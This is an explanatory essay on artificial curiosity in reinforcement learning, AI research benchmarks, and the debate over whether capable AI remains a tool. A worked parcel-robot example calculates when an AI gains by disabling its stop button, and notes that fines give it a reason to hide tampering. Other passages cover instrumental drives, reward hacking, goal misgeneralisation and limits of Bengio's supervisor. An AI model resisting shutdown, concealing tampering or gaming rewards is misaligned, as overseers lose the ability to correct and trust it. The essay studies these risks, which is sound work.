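The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built an early version of artificial curiosity in 1990. His program had a world model that predicted what it would sense after each action, and it received a reward whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model learned about one part of the world, its errors there shrank and the rewards stopped, so the program moved on. But parts of the world that behaved randomly never became predictable, and the program could keep collecting rewards there without learning anything.

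Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, solved this by rewarding improvement instead of error. In its simplest form, the reward is

*i* = (error before learning) − (error after learning).

Suppose a program's error on a learnable pattern falls from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.2 and 0.1, while its error on random static stays at 0.9. A program rewarded for errors does better by watching the static, whereas one rewarded for improvement gets 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 from the pattern and nothing from the static.

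Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random. The curious program's prediction errors fell up to ten times faster than those of a program that explored at random, because it concentrated on the places where it could still learn something. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, later argued that the principle explains the work of physicists, artists and comedians as well as the play of babies. The experiment was too small to support so broad a claim, but it showed that a machine can seek out what it has yet to learn.

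A simpler method counts visits. The program adds a bonus to the reward it expects from each place:

score = expected reward + *β*/√*N*,

where *N* is the number of visits so far and *β* is a number the engineer chooses. The square root comes from statistics, because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. With *β* = 1, the scores might look like this:

| Place | Expected reward | Visits | Bonus | Score |
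|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar place | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| New place | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New place, later | 0 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The program has found nothing in four visits to the new place, but it tries again because the new place scores 0.5 and the familiar place scores 0.4. After 16 visits, the new place scores 0.25, which is less than the familiar place would score without a bonus, so the program stops visiting the new place for good.

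Counting doesn't work directly in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice in exactly the same form. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by estimating how familiar each screen was. Their program used a model that gave every screen a probability. If the probability was *ρ* before the program saw the screen once more and *ρ*′ afterwards, the estimated count was

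*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ*′)/(*ρ*′ − *ρ*).

A rise from 2% to 3% gives a count of about 2, so the screen is still fairly new. A rise from 2% to 2.1% gives about 20. Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps where a player may need hundreds of correct moves before scoring. Most earlier programs had scored close to zero. Their program regularly got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

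An engineer can also turn this kind of curiosity down. Bellemare and colleagues set *β* to 0.05. With that setting, the new place in the example would have a bonus of only 0.025 after four visits, and the program would stay where it was.

### The noisy television

Random noise can still trap curious programs that are rewarded for prediction errors. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used prediction errors anyway because they knew of no practical way to measure learning progress in complex environments. They illustrated the danger with a program watching leaves move in the breeze. The program can never predict exactly where each leaf will be, so the leaves keep producing rewards even though they don't affect anything it does.

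Their solution was to filter out things that had nothing to do with the program's actions. One neural network looked at the scene before and after each action and learned to work out which action the program had taken. To do that, it needed to represent only the features of the scene that the action had affected. A second network predicted those features in advance, and the reward was proportional to its squared error:

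*i* = (*η*/2)‖predicted features − actual features‖²,

where *η* sets the size of the reward. The leaves drop out because they give no clue to what the program did. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program got through a large part of the first level without any reward from the game, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

Many of the same researchers then tried curiosity as the only reward in 54 simulated environments (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*). One version of the curious program outscored a program acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, although it was never rewarded for its score. Another version reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers suggested that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players on with new things to see. In some games, where exploring had little to do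 with scoring, the curious program did worse than the random one.

The programs also learned habits that nobody had rewarded directly. For example, staying alive became an instrumental goal because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When one program controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's software. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* reports that even against the game's built-in opponent, the program tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

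To test the noise problem, Burda and colleagues built a virtual maze of nine rooms with a goal in the farthest one. A program rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, the program usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the program an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs eventually learned to reach the goal. Filtering by action probably doesn't help much here, because the program changes the channel itself, so the picture on the screen is a clue to which action it took.

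OpenAI compares the trapped program to a gambler at a slot machine. People can also be captivated by chance, so this failure doesn't clearly separate them from machines. One difference is that gamblers sometimes win money, while the program got only surprise from the television.

### Back to *Montezuma's Revenge*

The same group found a way round the television problem that did not require measuring progress. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a neural network with random settings that never changed. It converted each screen into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), and a second network learned to predict them. The program's reward was the size of the second network's error:

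*i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖².

The numbers have no meaning, but each screen always produces the same ones. The error is therefore large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as similar screens come up again. A television that switches at random among a limited set of channels stops producing rewards once the second network has learned the numbers for each picture.

The method worked well on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Nine large runs averaged 10,000 points, compared with a human average of about 4,700, according to OpenAI. Each of those runs found between 20 and 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run in a smaller but longer experiment found all 24. In an experiment with no reward from the game, one program got through 21 rooms on curiosity alone.

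The programs needed far more experience than a child would. A typical run in the paper used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of non-stop play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. The new kind of curiosity may also have contributed less to the advance than it first appeared. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gave several methods the same, stronger learning algorithm and found that the 2016 counting method matched the newer ones on this game. The comparison left out some other techniques that had helped the 2018 program, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good at their best.

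Researchers have since returned to Schmidhuber's original idea. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a program rewarded for learning progress. Its reward shrank as it ran out of new things to learn in *Montezuma's Revenge*, then rose sharply when it entered a part of the game it had not seen.

### Choosing experiments

By 2026 machines were exploring research problems as well as games. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released that year, says the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to explore to discover the rules and the aim. That is fairly close to "getting into everything", at least on a screen.

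To solve an open problem in mathematics, a program may have to find and answer many smaller questions on its own, such as whether an intermediate result holds. But mathematicians stated the main problems and agreed that they mattered long before any program worked on them, so the proofs are evidence of exploration within problems that people chose.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of this ability in research. It tested AI models on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate program wrote the code and reported the results. This program was the same in every run, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best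 human attempt at each problem became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run on average, against $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly they reach good results.

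The models were less original than these figures might suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the final submissions. Many followed existing recipes, many combined published methods, and some altered a published method, but none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined methods and 8% altered one. The result therefore doesn't show that people can invent things machines can't. It may show only that neither needs to invent much to do well on a problem of this size.

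The experts did have an advantage in judging results. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also seem to explore better when told exactly what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts had known the rule, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Without the rule, the models usually built their own tests, as a human researcher would have to do.

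Models did worse on ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

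These results are compatible with TasteVal's. A score after each attempt shows whether a model needs to try something else. Without one, the model has to assess its first idea itself, and Hong's results suggest that models often get this wrong. An exploration bonus encourages the opposite of relying on the first attempt.

The weakness may not last. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. An Epoch researcher's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task.

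### Choosing the problem

Scientists now have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) notes that AI helps less in the laboratory, which one would expect given the slow progress of robot hands.

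This makes Gopnik's hard problem more important, because a longer list of hypotheses means more choices about which are worth testing. If a laboratory can test two hypotheses a week, and AI raises the number its scientists come up with from two to 20, the laboratory has to leave 18 untested each week. Whoever ranks the list largely decides what the laboratory will find out, even if someone else thought of every hypothesis.

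Some scientists already ask machines what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, 68% of them used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

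Machines can therefore propose problems when asked, but there is little evidence that they choose them well. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this ability, and they warn that their results may overstate progress if this part of research judgement is improving more slowly. Epoch's tasks included planning research projects, and no model met its standard on those either. The curious game-playing programs selected where to explore next without being set a question, but engineers had chosen both the game and the reward.

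A scientist who asks a model for ten research directions and picks one still has formal authority over what she studies, and she can reject all ten. But she can't easily notice a promising direction that the model left out. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that models give similar answers, which makes this worse, because scientists in many laboratories may be choosing from much the same ten ideas.

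### Caring about the answer

None of the experiments tested whether machines care about answers the way a person can. A doctor who wants to know why patients keep dying on her ward will go on asking after her manager tells her to drop it, and a wrong answer won't satisfy her even if it wins her a prize. The programs that ran on curiosity alone came closest to this, since they pursued novelty with no other task. But they lost their reward for a discovery as soon as it became predictable, and they used it only to reach the next one. Game scores can't settle the separate question of whether any program feels curious.

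Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts. Poor judgement would explain this just as well as indifference, because a model that mistakes a weak answer for a good one has no reason to try again.

The tool view doesn't depend on machines lacking all three abilities. It holds just as well if machines explore better than people do. A bloodhound follows a scent far better than its handler, but the handler decides whose scent it follows. The view can also hold if machines choose good problems, as long as people can reject their choices in time. It could hold even if machines care about something, as the example of horses shows.

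The argument that people will stay in charge because machines lack curiosity is weaker. It can no longer rely on exploration, so it depends on machines remaining poor at choosing problems, which is a forecast about engineering rather than a fact about human nature. A defender could say that however well machines choose questions, those questions matter only because they matter to people. That may be true, but it doesn't put people in charge, just as patients don't run a drug trial even though they care more than anyone about its result.

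If anything, building curiosity into machines could make them harder to direct. The *Pong* program that prolonged its games was rewarded for surprise and not for winning, but a program rewarded for both could behave similarly. Suppose winning a point earns 1 and each further exchange in the rally earns 0.01 for novelty. Prolonging the rally by more than 100 exchanges then earns more than the point does, so the rewards favor putting off winning. An engineer can fix this by reducing the reward for novelty, but she first has to notice that the program is prolonging the game.

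## The dispute over whether capable AI can stay a tool (from 2008)

If a curious program stalls, an engineer can change its rewards or switch it off. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that a sufficiently powerful system would try to prevent both. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, a robot built to play chess will serve that goal by resisting shutdown, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

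A chess-playing robot can't play when it is off, so shutdown is a bad outcome by its own standard. More computers and energy would let it play more or better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. If someone gave it a different goal, its future self would neglect chess, so it also has a reason to protect the goal it has. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He doubted that simple barriers would work, because a capable system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve.

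Omohundro also had to explain why a machine would pursue any goal so consistently. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays a dollar for each move to a city it prefers, it ends up where it started with three dollars less. He expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies. A theorem in economics shows that an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising the average value of some score. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the score measures, so a robot that always returns to its charger when told to can also be consistent.

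### Clever machines with foolish goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine clever enough to seize resources need not conclude that chess isn't worth it. His *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict, plan and find means to ends, which can serve any goal. A brilliant machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

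Some philosophers believe in moral facts that would move any fully rational being to act well. Bostrom replies that a machine could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He does accept that a very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and that a machine with a strong drive to become stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. It also allows for a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to obey its owner. The reason for alarm is Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

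Bostrom qualifies the argument more than Omohundro did. An agent may not gather resources if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits to it. An agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them. Software that can copy itself may not protect a given copy, provided another with the same goal keeps running. Its owner would then be able to stop one copy without resistance, but the work would continue elsewhere.

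### The robot and the stop button

The argument is easier to check with numbers. Suppose a robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else. It normally delivers 100 a day, but today there is a 20% chance that the dispatcher will switch it off after 50. If it leaves the stop button alone, it can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

The robot could instead disable the receiver that picks up the stop signal. That would take as much time as delivering two parcels and leave it with 98. A robot that only maximises its expected score would disable the receiver.

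In general, if the robot would deliver *N* parcels in a full day and *k* before a shutdown that has probability *p*, tampering pays whenever its cost in parcels, *c*, satisfies

*c* < *p*(*N* − *k*).

Here the right-hand side is 10, so the robot would give up as many as nine parcels to keep running, even if it had no fear of death or grudge against the dispatcher.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's only goal is a high parcel total for the whole day. It knows that the dispatcher might stop it, knows an easy way to prevent this, and expects no penalty for doing so. Changing any one of these assumptions can reverse the result.

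| Change | Score if it leaves the button alone | Score if it tampers | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 | Tamper |
| The chance of a shutdown is 1% | 99.5 | 98 | Leave alone |
| Tampering costs 12 parcels | 90 | 88 | Leave alone |
| Tampering also brings a 10-point fine | 90 | 88 | Leave alone |
| The robot gets credit for parcels it misses because of a shutdown | 100 | 98 | Leave alone |
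| Only the first 50 parcels count | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| Points measure value to the dispatcher, who stops the robot only when the remaining parcels would do 60 points of harm | 90 | 76 | Leave alone |

The fine works only if the dispatcher finds out about the tampering. If she detects it with probability *q*, the robot gains 10 by tampering and loses 2 + 10*q* on average, so it still benefits whenever *q* is below 0.8. To deter it, she has to catch at least 80% of cases, or raise the fine to 40 and catch at least 20%. Either way, the fine gives the robot a reason to hide what it has done.

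Credit for missed parcels makes the robot indifferent to shutdown only if the designer sets the right amount. If a robot stopped at 50 points receives 60 more as credit, it ends the day with 110 instead of 100 and has a reason to provoke the dispatcher into stopping it.

A limit on the score may not stop the robot, because it may be unsure of its own count. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. If it loses nothing by checking them, it might keep checking forever and acquire more resources to do so. The delivery robot might similarly deliver more than 50 parcels in case one had gone to the wrong flat.

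In the last row, the robot's goal itself is different. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed this kind of arrangement in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot treats the dispatcher's decision to stop it as evidence that continuing would be bad, so it has a reason of its own to keep the button working. That reason weakens if the robot comes to believe she often presses stop by mistake.

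Someone who shares LeCun's view can fairly read the table as a list of guardrails for engineers to install, and it shows that resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from intelligence alone. But the guardrails work only if engineers can put the intended score into the machine. Toner reports a saying among researchers that AI systems are "grown, not built". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody writes down its goals one at a time. Since 2016 researchers have tested whether systems trained this way learn the goals their designers meant.

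### Machines that never evolved

Many defenders of the tool view have answered a different argument, that intelligent machines will want power because intelligent animals do. In a 2015 Edge essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replied that people who fear AI project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence in general. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave an evolutionary version of this reply in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people seek dominance because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce in social groups, and that AI, which lacks this ancestry, won't have the urge unless someone puts it there.

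Two other Edge essayists reached similar conclusions. S. Abbas Raza, the editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, held that only a fully Darwinian process could give a creature its own purposes. Hannay (2015), in *Don't Just Think, Feel*, argued that machines would have to become more like people to be a real threat, and that almost nobody was trying to build such machines, since it was "much simpler and more fun to make more humans". He expected people and machines to keep complementing each other because machine intelligence was narrow and inflexible. That description was reasonable in 2015 but is much less accurate now, since the same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and plan household chores.

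The evolutionary argument doesn't refute the parcel robot example, because that robot has no urge to dominate anybody. Bostrom agrees with Pinker about human urges, and he opens his paper by warning readers not to attribute them to machines. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for the same reason. Most people, he points out, file tax returns without having a drive to file them. They do it because not filing would cause trouble and get in the way of other things they want. Pinker and Bostrom also agree that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it. It follows that a clever machine need not crave power, and need not care about people either.

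The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a related argument in 2018 in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He wrote that AI systems have no will of their own, much as Samuel had in 1960, and that the goals people set for them stay the same however good they become at the task. The parcel robot fits this description, and it disables the receiver because its goal has not changed. Domingos himself advised readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs.

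The evolutionary argument is still somewhat reassuring. If a designer gets the credit for missed parcels right, the robot has no remaining motive to resist, whereas an enslaved person would still want to be free whatever the compensation. But this holds only if machines don't acquire human motives by some means other than evolution. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who did evolve, and can imitate the characters in it.

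### A planner that only displays its plans

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also argued that people clever enough to build such a powerful machine would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it first. Holden Karnofsky had already suggested, while he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, how they might avoid giving it control at all.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, criticised the institute, which was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. He complained that Omohundro simply assumed that an AI would have goals. He gave the example of Google Maps, which is far better than most people at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone, since it has no overall quantity to maximise.

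Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a set of instructions. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A *tool AI* then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out.

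In the parcel example, a tool AI would do the same calculations as the robot. It would report that leaving the button alone yields 90 parcels and disabling the receiver yields 98. The dispatcher would read the second plan and reject it. The tool AI would still do the instrumental reasoning, but it would display the resulting plan instead of carrying it out.

Karnofsky also compared tool AI with the alternative, which was to give an extremely powerful agent a carefully designed goal and switch it on. He put the chance of disaster at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from feedback along the way. With a tool AI, people could examine its reasoning and try its suggestions a few at a time.

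Critics objected that a tool AI might still do harm by gathering the data it needs. Karnofsky answered that it could work with a fixed set of data and explain why more would help. Others told him that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He granted that this might happen, but he thought programmers that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security against them.

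### From plans to actions

AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* points out that a tool AI is easy to convert into an agent. Someone only has to tell it to keep generating actions that make a goal more likely, and have another program execute each one. The dispatcher's planner becomes the parcel robot once she connects its output to the wheels and stops reading the plans. Every improvement to the planner then also improves the agent.

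Even without that connection, the user has to recognise a bad plan. The 98-parcel plan might appear on the screen as "update receiver settings". This could happen without any intention to deceive, if the planner's designers told it to keep summaries short. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a realistic plan makes the most effective use of whatever its owner controls, and the AI itself may be one of the most effective of those resources. The best plan on the list could therefore begin by giving the AI more to do.

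Bostrom raised a deeper worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A sufficiently powerful planner has to manage its own search by deciding what to explore first and how to use its computing time. While doing so, it might produce a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it. If the software acted on that plan, the tool would have behaved as an agent before displaying anything. This is possible, but only if the search process has some way to act on the world, and Karnofsky proposed to leave that out.

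In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described in more detail how advanced AI could remain a tool. He expected it to take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task, a budget and an end point. Developing new services would also be a service, so progress could be very fast without any single agent improving itself. At the delivery firm, one service would plan routes, another would forecast traffic and a third would schedule charging. None would have the day's parcel total as its goal, so disabling the stop button would not help any of them do its task.

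Bostrom had argued earlier that a modern economy contains far too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler answers that the development of services can itself be automated. Developments in the last few years partly support Bostrom, because companies now apply one general model to thousands of tasks instead of training thousands of narrow ones. But they often run it in short, separate sessions, which preserves some of what Drexler wanted. That protection disappears if the firm adds a program that coordinates all the sessions and rewards that program for the total number of parcels delivered.

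### Why firms might prefer agents

Tools and agents are therefore easy to turn into each other, and what people choose to run matters more than what they could build. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would choose agents, and gave two reasons.

The first argument is economic. If a human takes up a fraction *h* of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, when a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the system's speed. Rivals who remove the person don't face this limit. Gwern also thought that customers rarely want advice for its own sake, as when someone asks for driving directions in order to get somewhere.

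People in the loop may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves but later mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mouse slips.

Carr defends the tool view, but on Rough Type he described what can happen when a firm lets software act at full speed. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a program with a hidden bug. Staff took 45 minutes to find and fix the problem, and in that time the program made more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second. The firm nearly went bankrupt, even though the program had no goals of its own and its owners had every right to stop it. Carr concluded that mindless machines carry enormous risks when they act alone. This fits poorly with his assurance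 that they will go on doing their programmers' bidding, because Knight's program also did that, in the sense that it ran the code they had written.

Firms have a reason to keep a reviewer if mistakes are expensive. If reviewing a task costs $50 and a missed fault costs the firm $4,000, dropping the review saves the firm money once fewer than 1.25% of tasks contain a fault that the reviewer would have caught. If each missed fault also costs other people $16,000, the review is worth its cost to society as a whole until the rate falls below 0.25%. Between those two rates, the firm gains by removing a check that the public would want to keep. Regulation or liability could close this gap, and Gwern accepts that such measures may slow the change.

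Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, as a tool might. It surpassed people only after playing against itself and trying positions that nobody had recorded. Gwern also argues that because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, it should do at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps.

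That argument shows only that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, not how much better it would be. Language models gained most of their early abilities by predicting text that people had written, without taking any actions. Reinforcement learning has since driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This history partly supports both sides, because passive prediction produced a great deal of intelligence, but AI companies still went on to use reinforcement learning.

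Gwern even disputes Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, which he suggests calling a "secret agent". Google constantly tests variations of its products on users to see which ones increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the app's directions change the congestion it then measures. But "agent" is a stretch, because people at Google choose what to test and what to keep. Toner's comparison of such cases to markets and bureaucracies is more useful. Markets and bureaucracies aren't minds, or tools that someone picks up and puts down, but it makes sense to ask what they are optimising for.

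YouTube is a clearer example. It used to choose videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which also accounts for later effects. Gwern cites a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher called the switch YouTube's biggest single improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state".

### What companies built

The record since then supports Gwern's prediction about demand. Toner said in 2025 that companies had very strong financial reasons to build systems that take on long, complicated tasks with little review. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about the laboratories and adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

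The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, tracks what agents can do. It comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent may take much more or less.

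| Source | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The first figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities public models would need for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

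The time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test contained few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

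Models also succeed less often on the untidy work that companies have. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios for the most capable models imply that they reach this reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

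These figures are relevant to whether people will go on approving each step. They don't show that an agent has a goal nobody gave it, since METR sets every task. An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, so at that rate no firm in the review example would drop the reviewer. But a person who checks 12 hours' worth of finished work has not approved the hundreds of actions that went into it. In Karnofsky's terms, the system has already gone from displaying plans to executing them. The user can still reject the result, which is enough for a piece of software but not for an action that can't be undone.

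Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Toner quotes, call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The word "should" implies that continued control is partly a choice. That position is easier to defend than LeCun's claim that systems cannot deviate from their guardrails, but it depends on people choosing to keep control even when their competitors do not.

### Bengio's proposal

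Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is trying to keep the most capable AI from being an agent. He and colleagues described the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue it.

They call the system a Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. Another uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Training rewards the system for explaining the world, not for pleasing people or imitating them, and it is meant to have no lasting goals that could guide its actions. In this respect it resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, though Bengio puts more weight on honesty about uncertainty.

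The proposal also addresses Gwern's point about slow human reviewers. A Scientist AI could supervise agents by estimating, before each action, how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and blocking it if the probability is too high. If the parcel robot proposed disabling the receiver, the supervisor would block it. Because the supervisor is a machine, it could slow the process much less than a person would.

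Setting the limit is hard. Suppose a fleet takes 10,000 actions a day and the supervisor blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If every action came just under the limit, nearly 100 harmful ones would get through each day. A limit of one in a million would reduce that to about one every 100 days, but the supervisor's estimates would then have to be accurate for events so rare that it might never have encountered one. The supervisor would also need to understand a plan about as well as the agent that made it.

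Gwern's argument about learning applies here too, since a scientist who can't run experiments learns more slowly than one who can. People could run the experiments that a Scientist AI suggests, but that would bring back the human delay. The design also doesn't stop someone from putting its answers into a loop and executing them. A delivery firm that installs the supervisor will also fail to deliver some parcels because of false alarms, and it will notice if a rival without a supervisor delivers all 100.

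## Experiments on whether trained systems pursue goals they were not given (from 2016)

A supervisor like Bengio's would have little to block if trained systems reliably pursued the goals their designers intended. Since 2016 researchers have tested whether they do. The experiments have looked for three different problems, which news reports tend to lump together as "going rogue". A system may exploit a badly written reward, getting a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It may learn the wrong goal even though the reward was right. Or it may act against its instructions to protect a goal it already holds.

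| What goes wrong | How it might happen to a delivery robot | Score on the designers' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited reward | The robot earns a point per scan, so it scans one parcel all day | High |
| Goal learned in error | Every customer in training had a blue door, so it delivers to blue doors | Low once customers have other doors |
| Goal protected against instructions | The dispatcher tries to stop the robot, but it has disabled the receiver | High unless someone notices |

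Rewriting the reward would cure the scanning but not the blue doors, because the robot's reward for correct deliveries was right all along.

### A boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for getting round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced.

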